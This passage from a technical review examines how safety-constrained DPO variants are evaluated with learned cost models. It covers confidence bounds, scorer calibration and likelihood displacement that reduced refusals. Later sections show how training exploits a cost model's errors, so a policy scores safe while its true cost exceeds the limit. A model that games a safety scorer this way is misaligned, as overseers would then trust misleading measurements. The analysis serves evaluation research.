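The weights contribute very little here. Correcting the scorer by its average error on the stored responses does about as well as the doubly robust estimate. Landesberg and Narayan's doubly robust methods ranked pairs of policies correctly 94.1% of the time, against 94.4% for scoring fresh responses and ignoring the log, although they had expected the doubly robust methods to do better.

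OTROPE converts each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning, then reweights the labelled responses so that, as a group, their vectors resemble those of the new policy's responses. This avoids probability ratios and lets texts with similar meanings count as close even when their wording differs. The method works if the labelled responses cover the regions where the new responses lie and if the scorer's error changes smoothly as the vectors change.

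Both assumptions are risky for safety, because one altered step can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one. OTROPE also needs a lot of data in the worst case, because its error shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the responses really vary. With $d_0=10$, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many labels. If the violation limit is 1%, an error of 0.01 is as large as the limit itself.

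Smoothing the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted theirs to rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, which raised the effective samples for the three changed policies to between 82% and 95%. The estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Presumably the adjusted weights were so close to 1 that every policy got roughly the stored average. For the same three policies, only 19% to 49% of the stored responses looked like text the target policy would typically write, and reweighting can't supply the responses that are missing.

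### Where DPO moves the probability

Preference training can move a model away from its stored data, so the responses missing from that data can matter. For example, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a stored pair, which moves probability to text that nobody has labelled.

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) derives the DPO loss from an optimization problem whose KL penalty covers only the stored responses. Under the best policy for that problem, both stored responses tend to lose probability.

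An earlier version, *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), traces the problem to the loss, which fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0002 meet that condition and leave 99.6% of the probability on other text.

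Their remedy adds a second condition, such as keeping the product of the two probabilities constant. In this example, the preferred response's probability must then rise to about 0.063 and the rejected one's must fall to about 0.003. They add a penalty for breaking the condition, so training only approximately enforces it. Even if it held exactly, 93% of the probability would be on text that the condition doesn't cover. The method may well make DPO more stable, but it doesn't establish that a safety constraint holds.

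Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report the clearest safety measurements in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. This can be harmless if the probability moves to text with the same meaning, but it can also cause serious problems.

The simplest experiment used small models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. The two answers have similar internal representations, so training that lowers the probability of "Never" also tends to lower that of "No". The words that become more likely are those aligned with the difference between the two representations, and that difference may have little to do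 with refusing or agreeing.

They then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rates on the training prompts had gone down:

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
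|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drops were similar on held-out prompts. The drift came from the training itself. These models had no competing helpfulness objective, and the stored responses were their own, so coverage was about as good as it could be when training began.

Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which is the "No" and "Never" situation again. To find such pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors across the tokens of each response, giving $H^+$ for the preferred response and $H^-$ for the rejected one. They then compute

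$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. On a general preference dataset, training on subsets with higher scores reduced the probability of the preferred responses more. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also helped, though less.

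These results don't show that DPO usually makes models less safe. The models are small, and Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training. Liu and colleagues' C-DPO also greatly lowered the measured cost. But a developer can't rule out displacement by looking at the loss, and stored labels are a poor way to find it because the text that gains probability is the least likely to be in the log.

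### Drift in prompts

So far the prompts have stayed the same and only the responses have changed. But Du and colleagues' constraint also averages over the prompt distribution $D$. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the ideal policy chooses the best response distribution for each prompt separately, so changing $D$ doesn't change the policy, but it can change whether the policy meets the limit.

Suppose a model has an average cost of 2 on red-team prompts and −3 on benign ones. Whether its overall average meets a limit of zero depends on the mixture of prompts. It meets the limit if at most 60% are red-team prompts and violates it if more are.

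Violation rates also depend on which prompts users send. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 66.6% of the unsafe requests in Razin and colleagues' training set. If every such response counts as a violation and ordinary prompts produce none, the overall violation rate is about 0.7% when 1% of users' prompts resemble those requests, and 1.3% when 2% do. Only the first is within a limit of 1%. A model can therefore have a low violation rate on ordinary traffic and still comply with most harmful requests, while a high rate on red-team prompts doesn't measure how often users will receive unsafe responses.

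Reweighting is much more practical for prompts than for responses because it requires only a few ratios rather than a product over hundreds of tokens. If a developer reports the average cost for each category of prompt, anyone can multiply each average by that category's expected share and add the results. The method can't account for a category that the test left out or for changes within one, such as a new way of disguising a harmful request. A single overall figure, like Liu and colleagues' average cost or Wachi and colleagues' win rate on 83 red-team prompts, can't be adjusted even in this way.

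### Scorer errors on unfamiliar responses

The obvious alternative to reweighting old responses is to sample new ones. Generating text is cheap, and if the responses come from $\pi$ itself then every weight is 1, however long they are. But the new responses have no human labels, so in practice a cost model or judge scores them. The true expected cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c-\hat c]$$

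Sampling more responses makes the estimate of the first term more precise but doesn't reduce the second term, which is the scorer's average error on this policy's text.

Liu and colleagues report an average cost of −0.58 over 10,000 responses. If the spread they report is a standard deviation, the sampling error is about 0.17, or somewhat more because five responses shared each prompt. But if the cost model scored this policy's responses 0.6 too low on average, the policy would violate the limit, and scoring a million more responses with the same cost model would not reveal the violation.

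Landesberg and Narayan again provide the nearest measurement of such errors on responses from a model that didn't supply the scorer's training data, though for quality scores rather than costs. They used GPT-4.1 nano as a cheap judge and fitted a correction so that its scores matched GPT-5's on responses from the original model. They then applied the same correction to the other policies' responses to the same prompts. Average errors were indistinguishable from zero for the 405B model and for the changed system prompt, but the corrected scores overestimated the deliberately unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

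This is fairly encouraging for ordinary changes of model and discouraging for unusual ones. A newly safety-trained policy might belong to either group, especially since training can steer the policy toward responses the scorer gets wrong. Xiang and colleagues show that the bias left after an unweighted correction equals the difference between the scorer's average errors on the old and new text, so one can't assume that its average error on the stored responses carries over.

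Landesberg and Narayan recommend having the trusted rater score about 50 to 200 responses from each new policy and checking whether the average error is zero. This check would have caught the unhelpful policy. But it tests only the average, so a scorer that is too harsh on borderline responses and too lenient on very harmful ones could pass.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that cost models trained on comparisons learn the order of costs better than their size. Such a model may therefore classify responses correctly but underestimate their average cost. Suppose four responses have true costs of −1, −1, −1 and 10, which average 1.75. A model that scores the first three correctly but gives the last a 2 still ranks them correctly and identifies the unsafe one, but its average is −0.25, which wrongly meets a limit of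 zero.

Safety labels do little to correct this. The standard loss pushes the score of an unsafe response upward, but by a score of 5 the push is below 1% of its maximum. Li and colleagues therefore shift the loss so that unsafe examples have to score well above zero. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, but not that the tail matches the true one. Their experiments use simulated control tasks, where one collision can lead to several more, and the true costs of text may be less extreme. If they are at least as extreme, an estimated average cost slightly below zero could be wrong even when the responses are fresh and the cost model classifies them all correctly.

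## Scores from learned cost models

Most papers on offline safety training check their constraint by scoring new responses with a cost model, despite the errors such models make on unfamiliar text. The check has four steps:

1. Draw prompts, usually from the test part of the dataset that supplied the training pairs.
2. Have the finished policy write one or more responses to each prompt.
3. Run the cost model on each prompt and response together, which gives one number per response.
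4. Average the numbers to estimate the expected cost, or count those above zero to estimate the violation rate.

A learned cost model scores responses without human readers, so a developer can repeat the check for every candidate model. The sampling settings affect the result because the constraint applies to the policy's own probabilities. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, which makes the same network a different policy with a different expected cost. Liu and colleagues also cut responses off at 512 tokens, so the check would miss anything harmful after that point.

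### Where zero comes from

The scorers in this literature are mostly two public cost models from the Safe RLHF project, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost and beaver-7b-unified-cost ("v1.0" and "unified" below). Each training item for a Safe RLHF cost model has a prompt, two responses, a judgment of which response is more harmful, and a separate safe or unsafe label for each. Write $y_1$ for the more harmful response and $y_2$ for the other, and let $s$ be 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

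$$\mathcal{L}(c)=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)\big]}_{\text{pairwise part}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_1c(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_2c(x,y_2)\big)\big]}_{\text{safe/unsafe part}}$$

The pairwise part of the loss is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The safe/unsafe part is small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. Adding the same amount to both costs doesn't change the difference between them, so the pairwise part stays the same, but the safe/unsafe part changes.

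Suppose annotators labelled $y_1$ unsafe and $y_2$ safe. The rows below differ only in an amount added to both costs:

| Costs of $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Pairwise part | Safe/unsafe part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.127 | 1.362 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| −2 and −4 | 0.127 | 2.145 |

The safe/unsafe part of the loss is lowest when zero lies between the two responses' scores. Without it, a cost model could rank every pair correctly and still have zero anywhere on its scale.

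The labels give zero a meaning, but they constrain the size of the scores less. Liu and colleagues report an average cost of −11.64 for one of their models. If a cost $c$ meant that a share $\sigma(c)$ of reviewers would call the response unsafe, only about one reviewer in 114,000 would call a response with that cost unsafe. No preference dataset has enough labels to support such a number. One likely reason for the extreme scores is the pairwise part of the training loss. When annotators agree which of two responses is worse, this part keeps falling as the gap between their costs grows, even if both responses are safe. A policy could therefore lower its average cost by giving safe responses that score even lower, without giving fewer unsafe ones.

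Zero can also be in the wrong place for particular kinds of prompt. If the cost model's scores are too low for medical questions, for example, all responses to a medical question share the error.

### C-DPO's test

Liu and colleagues ran their test on five models, using five responses from each model to each of 2,000 prompts. The prompts came from the test set of BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The models were two C-DPO models, the supervised model that training started from, a DPO model trained only for helpfulness, and Beaver-v1, the reinforcement-learning model from the Safe RLHF project.

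The mean and spread in the table are their results. The other columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that the spread is a standard deviation and, for the share above zero, that the costs follow a bell curve.

| Model | Mean cost | Spread | Share above zero | Upper bound, 10,000 observations | Upper bound, 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% | 10.95 | 11.36 |
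| DPO | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% | 12.76 | 13.14 |
| Beaver-v1 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% | −11.47 | −11.27 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% | −9.27 | −9.01 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% | −0.31 | +0.03 |

An *upper confidence bound* is a value computed from a sample that has only a small stated probability, here 5%, of falling below the true quantity. For a large sample it is the mean plus $1.645\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of independent observations. The right $n$ is unclear here because five responses share each prompt. It is 10,000 if all 10,000 costs are independent, but 2,000 if the five responses to a prompt always have the same cost, because they then count as one observation.

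The choice matters only for C-DPO with λ = 0.4, the model Liu and colleagues prefer, because its bound is below the limit in one case and just above it in the other. The correct bound is presumably in between. If the costs of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about −0.10, and it reaches zero only at a correlation of about 0.86. So the model probably meets the limit on prompts like these, as this cost model scores them, but only narrowly. Using 10,000 different prompts with one response each would have given a tighter bound for the same amount of scoring.

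The checks between training rounds were noisier. With 4,000 scores and the same spread, the standard error is 0.26 if all the scores are independent and 0.53 if the four responses to a prompt count as one observation. A policy with an expected cost slightly above zero could easily pass this check, and choosing the highest-reward model among those that passed makes it more likely that such a policy is selected. Testing on separate prompts afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did, guards against this error.

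The 49% in the table depends on the bell curve, but three other considerations suggest that the violation rate is far from negligible.

First, Liu and colleagues describe the spread in their text as a variance. If 16.70 is a variance, the standard deviation is only 4.09, but the estimated share above zero is still 44%.

A differently shaped distribution could lower the share of responses that score above zero, but the share could be close to zero only if some scores were very extreme. If the spread is a standard deviation and every score lies between −40 and 40, at least 8% of the responses must score above zero, whatever the distribution's shape. The share would be that low only if every score were exactly −40, 0 or 40, so the real share is probably much higher.

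Liu and colleagues plot the reward and cost of each model's responses, with a line at a cost of zero. They describe the DPO model's responses as mainly harmful and most of Beaver-v1's as below zero, which fits the estimates of 75% and 13%. They report more harmful responses at λ = 0.4 than at λ = 1 but give no number. They could have counted them without further sampling, because they had already scored every response.

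Their sample responses also show that a low average cost can hide unsafe answers to particular prompts. Beaver-v1 has the lowest average cost of the five models, yet it answered the smuggling prompt by recommending an experienced smuggler, payment in cash and a false name. The λ = 1 model, whose average is about two points higher, gave a harmless answer. One prompt isn't enough to determine which model is safer.

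### Averages and counts side by side

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report both the average cost and the share of responses with a cost at or below zero. Their constraint, the strictest of the three kinds, allows no unsafe responses. Besides swapping pairs, SafeDPO discards those in which both responses are unsafe. It also adds a *safety margin* Δ to the loss, which pushes the model harder to separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

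Each model generated one response per test prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with about 3,000 test entries. The main results use scores from the unified cost model, and the scoring was repeated with v1.0. The comparison includes DPO models trained on different preferences and a reinforcement-learning model trained for the study with Safe RLHF. "Filtered DPO" is ordinary DPO on the pairs whose preferred response is safe.

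| Model | Mean cost, unified | Above zero, unified | Mean cost, v1.0 | Above zero, v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 2.24 | 61.4% | 3.53 | 64.0% |
| Filtered DPO | 0.19 | 49.5% | 0.53 | 51.1% |
| DPO for harmlessness | −3.21 | 23.2% | −3.96 | 27.0% |
| SafeDPO | −5.92 | 2.8% | −7.65 | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | plotted only | plotted only | −11.82 | 8.8% |

A model can pass a check on its mean cost even when many of its responses exceed the limit. When Kim and colleagues added a safety margin of 2 to filtered DPO, its mean cost fell to −0.66, which meets a limit of zero, but 44% of its responses still had costs above zero. With a margin of 10, the mean was −1.39, which also meets the limit, and 38% of responses had costs above zero.

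These counts also make the bell-curve estimate for C-DPO more believable. On the v1.0 scale, responses from filtered DPO have a mean score of 0.53, and 51% score above zero. For the supervised model that Kim and colleagues started from, the mean is about 1, and 55% score above zero. The prompts and models differ from those in C-DPO's test, but a mean near zero again occurs with a violation rate near one half.

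The mean cost can rank models in the wrong order. Under v1.0, Safe RLHF has a much lower mean cost than SafeDPO but more than twice as many responses above zero. The v1.0 model closely resembles the one used to train Safe RLHF, which probably lowers Safe RLHF's mean. The same reversal occurs between SafeDPO models of different sizes under the unified scorer. The 13-billion-parameter model has a mean of −5.57 and 3.0% of responses above zero, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model has a lower mean, −6.30, but 3.6% above zero.

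Changing the cost model affects the mean cost more than the violation rate. For the four models with both sets of figures, the violation rates differ by less than 4 percentage points, while the mean cost moves from −5.92 to −7.65 for SafeDPO and from 2.24 to 3.53 for DPO trained for helpfulness. This would be expected if the two cost models place zero at roughly the same point but use different units. Mean costs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same cost model.

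The cost model scored 2.8% of SafeDPO's responses above zero, so the policy breaks SafeDPO's own constraint unless all of those scores are wrong. The figure ranges from 2.1% to 4.5% across the five model sizes. Kim and colleagues prove that the best possible policy for their objective never gives an unsafe response, but a trained network only approximates that policy.

Nearly all of the reported percentages are multiples of an eighth of a percent, which suggests a sample of 800 responses rather than one for each of the 3,000 test entries. If so, a measured rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish SafeDPO from ordinary DPO but too large to check whether a model meets a limit of, say, 3%.

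### How accurate the counts are

Kim and colleagues also had people label responses from three of the models, which allows a rough check of the cost model. Five annotators labelled two responses to each of the last 100 test questions.

| Model | Unsafe, human labels | Above zero, v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 57.0% | 54.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| SafeDPO | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The figures agree to within about two percentage points. This is good evidence that v1.0 can distinguish a mostly safe model from a mostly unsafe one, but weaker evidence about any single response, because false alarms and missed violations can cancel out in a total. Small absolute errors also matter more when the rate is low. The human rate for SafeDPO is about twice the unified scorer's 2.8%. Chance could explain much of that difference, since there were only 200 responses on a subset of the questions,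 but a developer with a limit of 4% would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

An accuracy figure for the cost model wouldn't resolve this. Let $p$ be the true violation rate, $t$ the share of unsafe responses that score above zero, and $a$ the share of safe responses that do so by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$\text{measured rate}=t\,p+a\,(1-p)$$

Two cost models could each be 89% accurate on a test set in which half the responses are unsafe, yet make different errors. One might catch 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, while the other catches 78% and wrongly flags none. A measured unsafe rate of 2.76%, SafeDPO's figure, would imply a true rate of about 1.0% with the first model and 3.5% with the second.

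A developer therefore needs to measure $t$ and $a$ separately, on responses like the new policy's. Safety training makes $t$ particularly hard to estimate because it makes unsafe responses rare. If 3% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 200 contains about six of them, too few to tell whether the cost model misses one in ten or one in three. Labelling extra responses with high scores helps estimate $a$, but the violations the cost model misses are the ones with low scores.

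### A limit in one unit and results in another

For Primal-Dual DPO, the published averages can't settle whether the version with an adaptive λ met its limit. Du and colleagues adjusted λ using the unified cost model but scored the finished policies on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set with v1.0. They tried four cost limits:

| Cost limit in training (unified) | Mean cost on the test set (v1.0) | Mean reward |
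|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Only the policy trained with a limit of 1.4 scores within its limit, but the limits are on the unified model's scale and the test scores are on the v1.0 scale. As the SafeDPO results show, a limit on one scale needn't correspond to the same number on the other. The policies might all meet their limits according to the unified model, which was used in training. Scoring the same test responses with that model would have shown whether they do.

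Du and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off in which a looser limit gives more reward and more harm. The results move in that direction, but raising the limit by just 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, coincides with a rise of 1.49 in mean cost and 5.71 in reward. A change that small seems unlikely to have had such a large effect. With only 20 training steps, λ may not have had time to settle, and much of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

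Their preferred limit, 1.495, is also much looser than the limit of zero in their theory. Under their own assumption about reviewers, about 82% of people would call a response with that cost unsafe. They chose 1.495 because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but it makes the limit a tuning parameter rather than a safety requirement.

The results for a fixed λ are easier to interpret. With λ = 3, the mean cost on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set was −10.60, so far below zero that ordinary sampling error could hardly matter. When Du and colleagues used only 1% of the helpfulness data, the mean cost fell further, to −12.12, and the mean reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69. The constraint is easy to satisfy when a developer is willing to give up helpfulness. None of these averages shows how many responses had a cost above zero.

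### Measuring a margin over the reference policy

MoCAN's constraint requires the new policy's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a chosen margin. To test the method, Huang and colleagues chose eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4 (a negative margin lets the new policy be slightly less safe), calculated λ for each, and trained a model with it. They then sampled two responses to every distinct test prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and scored them with v1.0, using the negative of the cost as the safety score.

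The test measures the difference between the two policies' scores, so the cost model's zero point doesn't affect the result, and neither does any error that is the same for every response to a prompt. Errors that affect the two policies' responses differently don't cancel.

Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval for each measured improvement. They obtained it by *bootstrapping*, drawing 1,000 new samples from the existing scores with replacement and recalculating the improvement for each to see how much it varied. The predictions made before training matched the measured improvements well, and Huang and colleagues describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied".

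The trained policy should be expected to only nearly meet the margin, because the method chooses the smallest λ that is predicted to reach it. With no allowance for error, the policy is about as likely to fall slightly short as to do slightly better. The lower end of the interval would have to be at least 2.8 to show that a policy meets a margin of 2.8. A developer could achieve this by training for a somewhat larger margin than required.

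Predicting λ takes many responses to each prompt, because the sample must include the rare reference responses that the new policy will favour. When Huang and colleagues used fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculated λ tended to be too large for demanding margins, which favours safety over helpfulness. The number of prompts mattered less, and λ stabilised at around 600. Testing a finished policy only requires estimating its average score, so adding prompts usually helps more than adding responses to each prompt.

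Kim and colleagues later retrained both one-shot methods and scored them with the unified cost model, which shows how they do against an absolute limit:

| Method | λ | Mean cost | Above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 1.64 | 59.5% |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 1.59 | 59.9% |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 0.91 | 54.9% |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 0.24 | 50.3% |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 0.38 | 51.6% |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | −3.94 | 12.1% |
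| PeCAN | 3.2 | −4.33 | 9.4% |

None of the four MoCAN models meets a limit of zero, and at least half of each model's responses score above it. Huang and colleagues promised only an improvement over the reference policy, so this doesn't contradict their claim.

### What each paper lets a reader decide

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the scorer's verdicts are correct. SACPO and PeCAN have only win rates, which don't measure average cost.

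| Method | Source | Safety results | Prompts and responses | Scorer | Was the stated constraint met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Liu and colleagues | mean cost and spread | 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, five responses each | v1.0 | probably, by a small margin |
| SACPO | Wachi and colleagues | win rate | 83 red-team prompts | GPT-4 | can't tell |
| Primal-Dual DPO, λ = 3 | Du and colleagues | mean cost | PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | v1.0 | yes, for an average limit of zero |
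| Primal-Dual DPO, adaptive λ | Du and colleagues | mean cost | PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | v1.0, with the limit set in unified units | can't tell |
| MoCAN | Huang and colleagues | mean improvement with intervals; win rate | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, two responses each; Safe RLHF's prompts for the win rate | v1.0; GPT-4 Turbo for the win rate | nearly, by their account |
| PeCAN | Huang and colleagues | win rate | Safe RLHF's prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | can't tell |
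| SafeDPO | Kim and colleagues | mean cost and violation rate | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, one response each | unified, repeated with v1.0 | no, since some responses score above zero |

SafeDPO has the lowest violation rate of any model that Kim and colleagues scored with v1.0, but it is the only method in the table that fails outright, because its constraint forbids every unsafe response. C-DPO satisfies a much weaker constraint with perhaps half its responses scoring above zero. Whether methods satisfy their constraints is therefore a poor basis for comparing their safety, unless the constraints are the same.

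## Using the same cost model for training and evaluation

A cost model's scores are harder to trust when the same model also helped to train the policy. Training steers the policy towards responses that the cost model scores as safe, including unsafe ones that it mistakenly scores that way.

Liu and colleagues use one cost model, v1.0, at every stage of C-DPO: to label the 15,000 stored pairs (together with a reward model), to adjust λ, to decide which of the saved models meet the limit, and to score the final test. The other methods share less between training and testing:

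| Method | Who or what labels the training pairs | Who or what sets λ | Scorers in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | v1.0 and a public reward model | v1.0 | v1.0 |
| MoCAN | v1.0 and a public reward model | v1.0 | v1.0; GPT-4 Turbo |
| PeCAN | models that DPO trained on human labels | the same models | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Primal-Dual DPO, fixed λ | people | the developers | v1.0; GPT-4 |
| Primal-Dual DPO, adaptive λ | people | unified | v1.0; GPT-4 |
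| SafeDPO | people | no λ | unified; v1.0; GPT-4; people |

SafeDPO trains without a cost model, but the policy it produces may not be fully independent of the cost model used to evaluate it. The public cost models come from the project that released SafeDPO's training data, so the policy and the cost model may have learned from some of the same human labels, including the mistaken ones.

The cost model may also have been trained on the test prompts. Liu and colleagues say that its developers trained v1.0 on the "entire" BeaverTails dataset, which may or may not include the test part. Liu and colleagues also use "entire" for the data behind their own supervised model. The same doubt applies to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts in the other papers. If v1.0 was trained on the test prompts with labelled responses, it probably judges new responses to them more accurately than responses to unfamiliar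 prompts. The test would then overstate the cost model's reliability on other prompts, but there is no obvious reason it would make the policy look safer.

### What a shared scorer can show

Liu and colleagues used the same pair of scoring models for training and evaluation to keep the two consistent. They chose models that earlier studies, including Safe RLHF, had used, so that results would be comparable. They also relabelled the training pairs for their DPO baseline with the public reward model to make the comparison fair.

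Using the same cost model for training and evaluation is a reasonable way to test an algorithm. C-DPO takes a cost function as given and tries to find the most helpful policy whose average cost is below the limit, so checking whether it succeeded requires the same function. Huang and colleagues explicitly treat v1.0 as a stand-in for the true safety function, and test whether the improvement they predicted from the reference policy's responses appears in the trained policy. If they had used a different scorer for the test, the results would have mixed errors in the prediction with disagreements between scorers. Primal-Dual DPO's adaptive version has this problem because its limit and test results are on different scales.

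Evaluating a policy with the cost model that trained it is also a good way to detect failure. That model is likely to underestimate the policy's costs, so if the policy still exceeds the limit, the optimization has failed and no further test is necessary. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the policy may have passed by exploiting the cost model's errors.

### How training exploits scoring errors

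Suppose the reference policy gives a safe answer to a prompt 99% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time. The cost model correctly scores the safe answer at −2, but it scores the unsafe answer at −3 when its true cost is 3. If the two answers are equally helpful, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer by $e^{4}$, or about 55, which raises its probability to 36%. The average cost then falls from −2.01 to −2.36 according to the cost model, while the true average rises from −1.95 to −0.22.

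The same thing happens when the errors are small and random. Suppose the cost model's score is $\hat c=c+e$, where $c$ is the true cost and $e$ is an error. For each prompt, assume that the errors on the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and have nothing to do with the true cost or reward. The ideal policy for a given λ is then

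$$\hat\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda e}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor makes a response more likely when its error is negative, which is when the cost model underestimates its cost. Multiplying the normal density of $e$ by this factor gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda e}{\beta}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(e+\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\sigma^2\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

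This is a normal density with the same spread, but its mean has moved from 0 to $-(\lambda/\beta)\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat c]+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

The policy looks safer than it is by $(\lambda/\beta)\sigma^2$, even though the cost model is right on average about the reference policy's responses. Scoring more of the new policy's responses doesn't reduce the gap. With C-DPO's β of 0.1, its size in cost units is:

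| Standard deviation of the error | Gap at λ = 0.4 | Gap at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 |

C-DPO's preferred model, with λ = 0.4, has a measured average of −0.58. Under these assumptions, an error with a standard deviation of 0.38 would put its true average at the limit.

Huang and colleagues prove that a policy trained with an imperfect safety model misses its margin by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, the typical error in the difference between two responses' scores. The violation can still be much larger than $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ is measured on the reference policy's responses, before training has favoured the badly scored ones. In the normal example with σ = 1, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.4 and the violation is 4, so the constant would have to be at least 2.8 and would have to grow with λ/β.

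### How large the gap is likely to be

The figures in the table are for the ideal policy, and real training seems to stop well short of it. Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of 12.45 for the model trained with DPO for helpfulness alone (λ = 0) and −0.58 for C-DPO with λ = 0.4, a fall of 13.03. For normally distributed scores, the ideal policy would produce a fall of this size only if scores for responses to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 1.8. Across all prompts, the spread of the DPO model's costs was 18.63. Differences between prompts account for some of that spread, but probably not nearly all of it.

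Another way to estimate the gap avoids this problem. When training lowers the scores, part of the drop comes from lower true costs and part from more negative errors. Under the same assumptions, the share of the drop due to error equals the error's share of the variance in scores among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. This holds even if training moves only part of the way to the ideal policy, as long as it favours low true costs and negative errors equally.

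For C-DPO with λ = 0.4, the preferred model, the measured average cost fell by 13.03 and ended 0.58 below the limit of zero. That margin is 4.5% of the fall, so if more than 4.5% of the variance in the cost model's scores is error, the true average is above the limit. The scores would need a correlation of about 0.98 with the true costs to rule this out, which seems very demanding for a model of human judgments, so the preferred model quite possibly exceeds the limit. With λ = 1, the measured average fell by 21.92 to −9.47. Error would have to make up 43% of the variance to cancel that margin, and a correlation of about 0.75 would be enough, so this more cautious model probably meets the limit.

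Some features of C-DPO should make the gap smaller. The cost model influences the training loss only by deciding which of two stored responses is preferred, so an error has no effect unless it reverses their order. If v1.0 learned from those same responses, its errors on them are probably smaller than on new text. Training can exploit errors only if they follow a pattern the policy can learn, such as low costs for harmful advice in a formal tone.

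C-DPO's labeling method has the opposite effect. In theory, the labels should be random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, so a response whose combined score is higher by 0.1 should win about 52% of the time. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, so a very small scoring error can reverse a pair's label. When a preference always goes the same way, the DPO loss also keeps falling as the policy widens the ratio between the two responses, which weakens the restraint β is supposed to provide. MoCAN draws its labels at random, as the theory requires.

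A developer can also limit the gap without assuming that the policy is ideal or that the errors are unrelated to reward and cost. If the errors on the reference policy's responses to each prompt are normal with mean 0, then for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

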